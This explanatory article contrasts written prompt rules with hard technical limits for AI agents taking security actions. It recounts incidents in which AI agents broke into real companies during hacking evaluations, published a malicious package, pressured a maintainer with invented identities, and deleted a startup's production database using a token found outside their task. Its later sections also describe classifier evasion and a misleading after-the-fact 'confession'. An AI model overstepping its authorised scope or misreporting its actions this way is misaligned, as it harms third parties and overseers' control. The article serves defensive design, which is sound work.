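# Hard limits and written rules for AI agents that take security actions

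## What it means to block an action instead of forbidding it

An AI agent is a language model that acts on computer systems by calling software functions in a loop, using each result to choose the next call until it has finished the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing similarly. Companies now give agents security work, such as scanning hosts for weaknesses, cutting infected laptops off the network and logging in with administrators' credentials. These are *security actions*, meaning operations that probe or change a system's security or use privileged access to it. Agents must never take certain security actions. An agent's owners can forbid those actions in words, or set up the surrounding systems so that the attempt fails.

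In this invented example, an agent answers security alerts for a mid-sized company. It looks up the machine named in each alert, reads its recent activity and, if an intruder seems to be active there, isolates the machine by cutting every network connection except the one to the security software. This is the right response for most laptops. For a domain controller, the server that handles the organisation's logins, it is usually a disaster, because nobody can sign in, including the people who would have to repair the damage. The agent must therefore never isolate a domain controller. One night an alert reports a password-stealing program on DC01, which is a domain controller. The alert gives the agent good reason to isolate DC01, so it could break the rule without any malice.

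The model inside this agent produces only text. A *tool* is a function, such as a database query or a shell command, that the model can call to act on other systems. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps that the user carries out by hand. The invented agent has tools for reading alerts, searching machines and isolating them. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the loop, shows the model which tools exist, finds requests for tool calls in the model's text, and passes them on. A request to isolate DC01 therefore goes through several pieces of software before DC01 is disconnected from the network. An *enforcement point* is any component that can stop the action, such as a gateway, an operating system, a network proxy or the isolation service itself.

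The company can express its prohibition in at least six forms, which differ in whether the action would still fail if the agent tried its best to take it.

| Form | In the example | Would isolation still fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | "Never isolate a domain controller." | No |
| Trained refusal | The developer trained the model to decline to isolate critical servers | No |
| Classifier | A second model reads each proposed call and blocks those it judges harmful | Often |
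| Human approval | Each isolation waits for an analyst to agree | Yes, until the analyst agrees |
| Gateway rule | Software in front of the isolation service refuses calls that target a listed domain controller | Yes, for every call that passes through the gateway |
| Missing permission | The isolation service rejects the agent's credential for such machines | Yes, unless the agent can obtain a stronger credential |

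### Would it still fail?

"Tried its best" is an analytical device, not a claim about what agents want. An agent may attempt a forbidden action because it misread an alert, because an attacker hid an instruction in the data it reads (a *prompt injection*), or because the action seemed the quickest way to finish. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as untrusted because a guarantee that holds against any call the agent can express does not depend on knowing why the agent made it.

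The sentence in the prompt is a *written rule*, a prohibition in a prompt, usage policy or manual that works only if the agent follows it. The test assumes the agent doesn't follow it, and then nothing stops the agent from acting on DC01. A trained refusal isn't text the agent reads, but it belongs at the same end of the scale because it is part of the model it has to restrain. Training can make the attempt rare, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model trained never to do something still offers only a statistical assurance, which depends on the model's inputs.

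A model may recognize that a claim is forged and still act on it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports experiments that included tool calls based on forged claims. In 25 of 509 executed calls, the model identified the claim as forged and made the call in the same response. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not go ahead once they had detected a forgery, so the failure depends on the model. A company that relies on the model's own judgment as a safeguard therefore has to test it again when it switches models.

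*Hard limits*, at the other end of the scale, are technical controls that make an action fail whatever the agent decides. The gateway rule and the missing permission are both examples. Hard limits restrict the agent to a bounded set of actions, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) shows how this differs from good average behaviour. Its experiments put two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, behind a deterministic monitor, which applies fixed rules to each call. Of 156 attacks, 2 got through with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. All the successful attacks belonged to the same task, in which the rules permitted the action and the attack lay in the false content the agent wrote. Both models are weak by 2026 standards. That matters for the success rates, which varied with the model, but hardly at all for the kind of attack that could succeed, which the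 monitor's rules determined. In the example, a gateway can guarantee that DC01 stays connected, but it cannot stop the agent from isolating the wrong laptop or filing a false incident report.

The two hard forms have different weaknesses. The target service enforces a missing permission, so the agent cannot bypass it, but permissions are often coarse. The service may let a credential isolate all machines or none. A gateway can inspect the arguments of each call and distinguish DC01 from a laptop, but the agent can bypass the gateway if it also holds a credential that the isolation service accepts directly. The design by Millstone and colleagues keeps the credential behind the gateway, where the agent cannot access it.

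Whether a missing permission blocks an action also depends on who can change permissions. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder consider how to determine whether a user named O'Hara can access file X. One must check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can edit the access list, then whether O'Hara can change who may edit it. An agent that lacks the isolation permission but may assign roles to accounts, including its own, has no hard limit because it can grant itself the permission and then isolate DC01.

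Classifiers fall between hard limits and written rules. A classifier, or a second language model in the same role, is a *probabilistic check*: it blocks actions it judges harmful, but sometimes makes mistakes. It improves on a written rule because it is outside the agent, so the agent's decision alone can't carry an action through. But a determined agent can try to change the classifier's judgement by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a monitor that is right 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same request may bring the same refusal, while an agent that learns from refusals may need far fewer than 69 attempts.

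Human approval combines a hard limit with a person's judgement. The wait is a hard limit if the harness or gateway holds the call and the agent cannot release it. The decision is a judgement, usually based on a description that the agent wrote. Saltzer and Schroeder called this type of rule a *prescript*, a requirement that must be met before access and that involves human judgement, so abuse is "discouraged" rather than prevented. According to Millstone and colleagues, the mechanical part needs a channel the agent can neither read nor forge, an authorised approver, and an approval tied to every relevant detail of the held request. Without that tie, an agent could get approval for an action on a laptop and then send the call with DC01 as the target. The human part can become less reliable, since people who see many prompts start to approve them unread. Approval also changes the rule from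 "never isolate a domain controller" to "never without an analyst's consent". That may well be what the company wanted, but somebody should decide it deliberately.

### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" causes much confusion about these forms because it has two meanings. In a staff handbook, it means a written rule that readers are able to ignore, while in access control it means an expression that a machine evaluates on each request. The *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2013), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a common way to do this, in which the system compares attributes of the requester, the target, the operation and sometimes the circumstances (such as the time of day) with rules that define the allowed combinations. ObjectSecurity, a vendor of access-control software, cites the guide's terms for the two meanings, "natural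 language policy" and "digital policy", and sells a product that translates the first into the second.

Translating a handbook rule into a machine's rule can lose part of its meaning. The handbook's phrase "domain controller" covers any server that does the job, including one that an engineer set up this morning, but the machine's rule, perhaps written in a rule language such as Cedar, covers only what is labelled `domain-controller` in the company's inventory. If nobody labelled the new server, the gateway will let the agent isolate it, while a model that reads the handbook's sentence might recognise the server from its behaviour and leave it alone. This is a fair argument for keeping the sentence in the prompt as well. A company that "has a policy" against an action may have forbidden it only in writing, and the action is blocked only if an enforcement point somewhere applies the rule.

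### The reference monitor and its principles

The idea of a component that checks every action is over fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them could write programs on it. Existing defences kept outsiders away. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written with a panel of experts, concentrated on the *malicious user*, who has legitimate access and uses it to take over the system. An agent that holds valid credentials and writes its own programs is in much the same position, whatever its intentions.

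Anderson's proposal was the *reference monitor*, which checks each attempt by any program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a grid with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. In the example, the cell where the agent's row meets DC01's column contains "read activity" and lacks "isolate". Anderson set three requirements:

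1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it, with no path around it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The study applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But to read or write data on a device, the program called the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, which violated the second requirement. The supervisor itself didn't qualify as the monitor either. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and successful break-ins had already shown that it didn't resist tampering.

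A language model that has to police its own tool calls does badly on the same three points. Text in its input can change its behaviour, and nobody can examine the model completely. Anderson remarked that teams that tried to break into systems could find flaws, but a team that failed to get in had shown only that the system's security was unknown. A year of logs in which the agent never isolated DC01 is similarly weak evidence that it never will.

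Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes the system knows who is asking, communications are secure and the hardware works. The first assumption needs care with agents, because an agent that can state its own identity in a request can claim a more privileged one. Millstone and colleagues have the platform attach the identity separately from anything the agent writes.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from this experience and offered them as warnings, not absolute rules. Three of them apply directly to the alert agent.

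*Fail-safe defaults*, now usually called *default deny*, means that the system allows only what has been permitted and refuses everything else. The argument for it is that mistakes in rules that grant access are easier to notice. Such a mistake tends to refuse something legitimate, and someone soon complains. A mistake in a rule that excludes access tends to let something through, and normal use may never reveal it. "Refuse isolation of listed domain controllers" is a rule of exclusion, so the gateway would allow isolation of the unlabelled new server. Under "Allow isolation of listed staff laptops", the gateway would refuse because the new server is not on the list.

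*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If the gateway's check on Monday showed that a server was safe to isolate, and an engineer made it a domain controller on Tuesday, the saved result is wrong.

*Least privilege* gives every program and user only the access that the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. This is harder with agents than with ordinary programs. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but no one could have known this before the request arrived, and the next request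 will need different permissions. The alert agent has a narrower job, so its permissions are easier to set in advance.

The same tutorial contains an early version of the "would it still fail" test. Many systems in 1975 had features that prevented mistakes, so any breach was probably deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it wrong to claim that these systems provided any security. But they accepted that contracts or a code of ethics could protect information well enough in some settings, and a sentence in a prompt is worth having in similar settings.

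### The paths an action can take

A company can achieve complete mediation only if it knows every path through which its agents can act. For many agents the main path is the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for discovering and calling tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month. An MCP *server* offers tools, and a *client* inside the agent's application requests a list of them. Each entry has a name, a description and a definition of the inputs. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments, and the server carries it out.

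A company can block a call at the client, at the server or at a gateway between them. In the current version of the Model Context Protocol, each web request carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse every use of the isolation tool without reading the message body. But the alert agent has to isolate laptops, so the gateway needs to block only the calls that name DC01. That name is in the body, unless the server marks the argument to be copied into a header as well, an option that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) provides.

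The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to implement access controls and check their inputs, and it recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. These are written rules for developers, and the protocol's overview states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. Tools can also carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes every such label as a hint that clients must distrust unless they trust the server. A gateway that blocked only tools labelled "destructive" would therefore rely on each tool's author to label it honestly.

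An agent with a shell can get around a hard limit on the isolation tool. It could write a short program that contacts the isolation service directly, or log in to DC01 and switch off its network card. Switching off the card has the same result as isolating DC01 but doesn't use the tool, so a hard limit on the tool does not prevent the outcome. A *sandbox* closes some of these routes. It is an isolated place to run code, where the operating system or a virtual machine restricts access to files, the network and processes. The agent can run any program inside the sandbox, but that program cannot read an administrator's password file stored outside the permitted area.

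*Egress* is network traffic that leaves the agent's environment. Companies usually control it with a proxy that passes traffic only to listed destinations. If the alert agent's sandbox can reach only the tool gateway, the agent's home-made program cannot connect to the isolation service or to DC01, and the gateway comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that it be "always invoked". The company still needs to check the listed destinations, because any that can reach DC01 is another path to it.

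Some agents work through a graphical screen instead of named tools, which makes it hard to decide what a rule should refer to. A mouse click at certain coordinates doesn't reliably correspond to an action such as isolating a server. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, which applies its rules to the web requests that clicks produce. A rule can then match the request to isolate DC01, whichever button the agent pressed.

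### What a limit costs

Writing a rule into a prompt takes a minute, which largely explains why the method is popular. Hard limits take more effort and have other drawbacks too.

To build a block, someone has to translate tool calls into terms that rules can use, move credentials out of the agent's reach and close other routes to the same action. Developers told the MCP maintainers that authorisation takes up most of their integration time. Anderson warned in 1972 that security added to a finished system seldom works, so starting late adds work. The block then needs upkeep for as long as the agent runs, because the inventory of domain controllers and the tools both change.

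Delays vary widely. The filtering proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) added less than two milliseconds to each request. Human approval takes as long as an analyst needs to wake up and read the request, while the intruder keeps working. Approvals also use up human attention. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends setting a fixed budget and rate limit for approval requests and reserving human review for questions that rules cannot decide, such as whether a report is true.

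A *false denial* happens when a limit blocks a legitimate action. If DC02 was retired last month and now serves as a test machine, a stale list will keep the agent from isolating it when it is infected. *Lost capability* happens when the limit works as its designers intended but still makes legitimate work impossible. For example, an intruder may control DC01 so thoroughly that isolating it is the right decision, but the agent will be unable to do so.

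Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda measured this trade-off in 3,621 trials on simulated versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. Without their gateway, protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through, in 57.6% of trials. With the gateway, this happened in 0.2%. The share of tasks that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share in which they did useful work without a violation rose by 21.8 percentage points, which implies that much of the lost work had depended on breaking the rules. These effects may differ in size on live systems, because the test systems were simulated and the gateway was a simplified version of the company's own.

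A block can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python checks that examined a call's arguments and the state of a database, and these raised both safety and task success. The calls they stopped would have silently corrupted records that the rest of the task needed. A block could help the alert agent in a similar way, because with DC01 off the network, the agent might be unable to log in to the other machines it had to investigate.

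## Claude's intrusions into real companies during security tests

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that Claude had broken into real companies' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Anthropic meant the tests to run without an internet connection, and the models were told in their prompts that they had none. The tests depended on this hard limit, but nobody had checked that it was in place, and the machines were connected to the internet.

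The first account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve hidden data, the flag. A partner company, Irregular, supplied the environments. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full capabilities.

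Anthropic looked for such intrusions only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents across six runs. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

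### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. The model downloaded user records, deleted an account and read chat histories. It attacked this company in four runs. In all four, it eventually described the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

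Claude Mythos 5 found a document inside its exercise that told the fictional company's developers to install a certain software package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry most Python programmers install code from, so the model published a malicious one under that name. PyPI removed it within an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the clocks showed 2026, and it later believed the scanners were scripted actors.

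The last of the three was an unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target disappeared when the exercise machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. When it recognised the company as real, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

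In July Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, supports that caution. Researchers replayed the transcripts by restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing the text, and observing what it did next. When restarted from the point where it had originally stopped, the research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its good behaviour in the July account may have been luck.

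Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it judged that reasoning to be biased towards finishing the task. When Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classed 79% as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions.

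### A block that nobody tested

The sentence about internet access described the environment but prohibited nothing, so it was not a written rule. Because the description was false, it made matters worse: a model that accepted it would have reason to treat every system it could reach as part of the exercise. Targets in these exercises normally look realistic, so realism alone would not have shown that a system was outside the exercise. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the flag. With no network block and no instruction to stay inside the test environment, only the models' training could keep them out of other people's computers.

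The other failure was in verification. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular for the open connection, which neither company noticed until Anthropic's review in July. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that normal use may never reveal this kind of mistake, and here the exercises still ran with the network open.

A single test request could have revealed that Opus 4.7's environment had a direct internet connection. The research model reached the internet through its target machines, which had their own connections, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise. But a test from the model's starting machine would probably have missed both of these routes. Meeting Anderson's "no path around it" requirement meant testing the block from every machine and account that the agent might take over.

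After finding transcripts that its July review had missed, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it with a command provided for that purpose. The command was another untested control, and it didn't work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and it also went on to break into a third party's machine.

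In replays of the research model's run, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of the target disappearing. This doesn't excuse the intrusions, but it suggests that some of the pressure towards them came from tasks that had become impossible and that the model had no way to end.

Operators also need to test their own means of stopping a run. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

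### Would a statement of scope have been enough?

Anthropic's network block had failed, but in July the company suggested that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope. This is considerable support for written rules, since such an explanation takes almost no effort to write.

The September replays partly test the idea. Researchers added text at points where the models were about to act against real systems, then counted how often the models continued.

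| Model | Text added to the replay | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the real site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of scope immediately before the model's turn | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, one turn earlier | 45% |
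| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, two turns earlier | 55% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 60% |

The results for Opus 4.7 favour Anthropic's suggestion. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already accepted that it was. The model had assumed the company was a permitted target because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. An explicit prohibition corrected that assumption. Even the notice on the site stopped most of the harmful activity, and nearly all that remained was reading.

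Yet Opus 4.7 also recognised a real business and kept attacking it, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a model. When asked during replays whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had none. So the model could apply the right principle when asked, but it raised the question of ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. A written rule has the same weakness whenever its wording doesn't cover the case, because the agent has to notice that there is something to ask.

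The outlook is worse for Mythos 5. The reminder worked well when it was the last thing the model read, but lost much of its effect after the model took a few more turns. In the real run, the model settled on its plan after more than 60 actions and published the package after about 1,400, so a sentence in the opening prompt would have been far back in its context by then. Anthropic suspects that the model's earlier steps built up a momentum that later instructions had to overcome.

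The opening sentence may still be defensible, because the replays began when the model was already close to harmful action, and a limit stated at the outset might have kept it from moving toward such action. Anthropic came closer to testing this with a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

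These rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour and the models were right when they reasoned that the environment was fake. But Mythos 5 usually went beyond its stated scope. In other simulations, models justified bypassing explicit prohibitions, for example by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry did not count as attacking the registry. A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have kept Opus 4.7 away from the real company, but there is much less reason to think that it would have stopped Mythos 5.

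Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A prompt that fails very rarely can pass any test of reasonable size and still not prevent an intrusion when a company runs its exercises more than 100,000 times.

### The British case, where the connection was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' classifiers.

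AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

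Nobody had told these agents that they were offline, so a false statement about the network can't explain what they did. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone either. AISI says such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its scope, but the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

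The agent was also less confused about the network than in Anthropic's case. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent judged that GitHub, which hosted the project, was "genuinely real" but still appears to have treated the developers there as part of the test. AISI remains cautious about when the agent understood that its actions had real effects. If iTnews' reading is right, an accurate description of the network would not have been enough, because the agent could accept that the website was real and still misjudge the people on it.

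Virtual machines imposed one hard limit by separating the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out, so the incident did not test how strong that barrier is. No comparable barrier separated the agents from the public internet. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI judged that in several cases people's vigilance prevented harm, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

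### What changed, and what it cost

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices, and follows them itself:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's own service, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox.
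- Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation. They also have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet access.
- Testers confirm that the task can be solved.
- The prompt says what is in and out of scope, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor follows each run as it happens, alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model leaves its scope.

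This list still includes the written rule, now worded as a rule, and no longer relies on someone's assurance that the network block exists. Anthropic also built a classifier for its own evaluations that checks for attempts to escape or signs of unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

When Anthropic ran its monitors on the incident transcripts, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. In the most serious case, an older monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it relied on the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A probabilistic check that relies on an agent's explanations without verifying them can repeat the agent's mistakes.

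The classifiers in Anthropic's public products would have stopped all three of the incidents disclosed in July. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), before the models had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would have stopped a properly contained exercise just as quickly, a false denial of the whole test, so Anthropic leaves them out of its hacking evaluations.

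Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. It also suspended some of the riskier environments in which it trains models by trial and error. Those pauses lasted several weeks, and at the end of August some environments were still waiting for manual review. AISI also paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, after several teams had worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and test design.

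Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, in an effort that began in April, before anyone knew of the intrusions. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. The effort included setting Anthropic's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits that it missed evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. The hard limits on its clusters gave no protection in those environments, where its models were also running.

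Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an investigation with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers were getting the same access to internal systems as employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR also published in October, is separate from that investigation and uses only the company's August risk report.

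The lasting drawback of cutting off internet access is that tests become less realistic. Real attackers download tools and use public services, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do in their hands. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, and the institute now requires a positive reason for granting it. AISI hopes to keep much of the realism through finer network controls, and Anthropic will consider internet access where it and the outside tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Both approaches take more engineering than disconnecting the network, and both must meet the standard AISI (2026) set in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

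## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

In April 2026, three months before Anthropic found Claude's intrusions, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was doing routine work on a developer's machine. Once it had decided to delete the data and found a credential that let it do so, only the hosting service could have stopped it.

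PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X. The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS hosted its systems with the cloud provider Railway. According to Crane, events went as follows:

1. The agent was working in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a version of the software for trying out changes before customers use them, when it met a credential mismatch.
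2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, the storage attached to a Railway service.
3. It looked for an access token, a string that proves to Railway that the sender has permission to act, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The request named a volume but no environment, and the volume held the production database.
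5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The backups stored in the volume went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent sent the request with `curl`, a general-purpose command-line program, so a rule in Cursor that covered only Railway's own tools would not have applied to it.

### The date and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane posted about it on Saturday and dated it to "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database gives the same date. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, but Sunday was the day after Crane's post.

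Accounts differ on whether all the data was recovered. On Saturday, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, with everything newer missing. Customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was back up "with all their data". The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap remained. A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also mentions "significant data loss".

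A full recovery is more likely. Crane had already contacted lawyers and would have had good reason to contradict Railway if three months of bookings were still missing. Instead, he praised Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, for restoring the data within 30 minutes of getting involved. The reported gap matches Saturday's post, so the later accounts probably copied it from there. The 30-hour outage in the OECD entry probably comes from the post too, because Crane had been waiting 30 hours when he wrote it. PocketOS was without its current data for about two days.

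### The written rules and the "confession"

Crane says the agent had explicit safety rules, some from Cursor's system prompt and some from PocketOS's project configuration. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, its answer quoted two of them:

- Never guess. (The original is in capitals, with an expletive.)
- Never run destructive or irreversible commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks.

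The agent then listed four failings: guessing instead of verifying, taking a destructive action without being asked, not understanding the action before taking it, and not reading Railway's documentation. Crane treats this as an admission that the agent broke every rule it had. But the second rule is about git, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command. The agent extended the rule to cover the deletion, reasonably, since deleting a volume is far worse than overwriting code. The first rule does apply, but an agent that is confident in a wrong assumption may not notice that it is guessing. PocketOS's rules therefore failed partly because none of the quoted rules clearly prohibited what the agent did.

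This "confession", which news coverage emphasised, is weak evidence about the cause. The model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question that presupposed a fault, with the rules and the bad outcome in its context. A model can write a plausible explanation from that material whether or not that explanation describes what caused the earlier action. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, which would make an apology more likely. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's agent gave a similar account, including that it had panicked, after it reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze. The PocketOS agent's answer contains one useful hypothesis, that the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The reasoning it wrote before sending the request would be better evidence for this, but Crane's post does not include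 it.

The request and the token's permissions are much stronger evidence, and both concern Railway's side. Crane reached a similar conclusion about where protection belongs, calling system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

### Restricting the token

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. That was partly wrong. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but this one covered Crane's whole account. Railway's *Public API* and Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* describe the current choices, which would have affected the deletion differently:

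| Credential | What it covers | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access | Yes, and the agent had one |
| Workspace token | One team's workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment | No |
| Project token for production | The production environment | Probably, since Railway documents no limit on its operations |
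| OAuth token with a viewer role (issued when a user authorises an application) | Workspaces or projects the user selects | No |

Restricting the token to one environment might not have prevented the deletion. The token was meant for managing domains, and customers' domains normally point to production. If it needed access to production, only a restriction by operation, such as letting it change domains but not delete volumes, would have blocked the deletion request.

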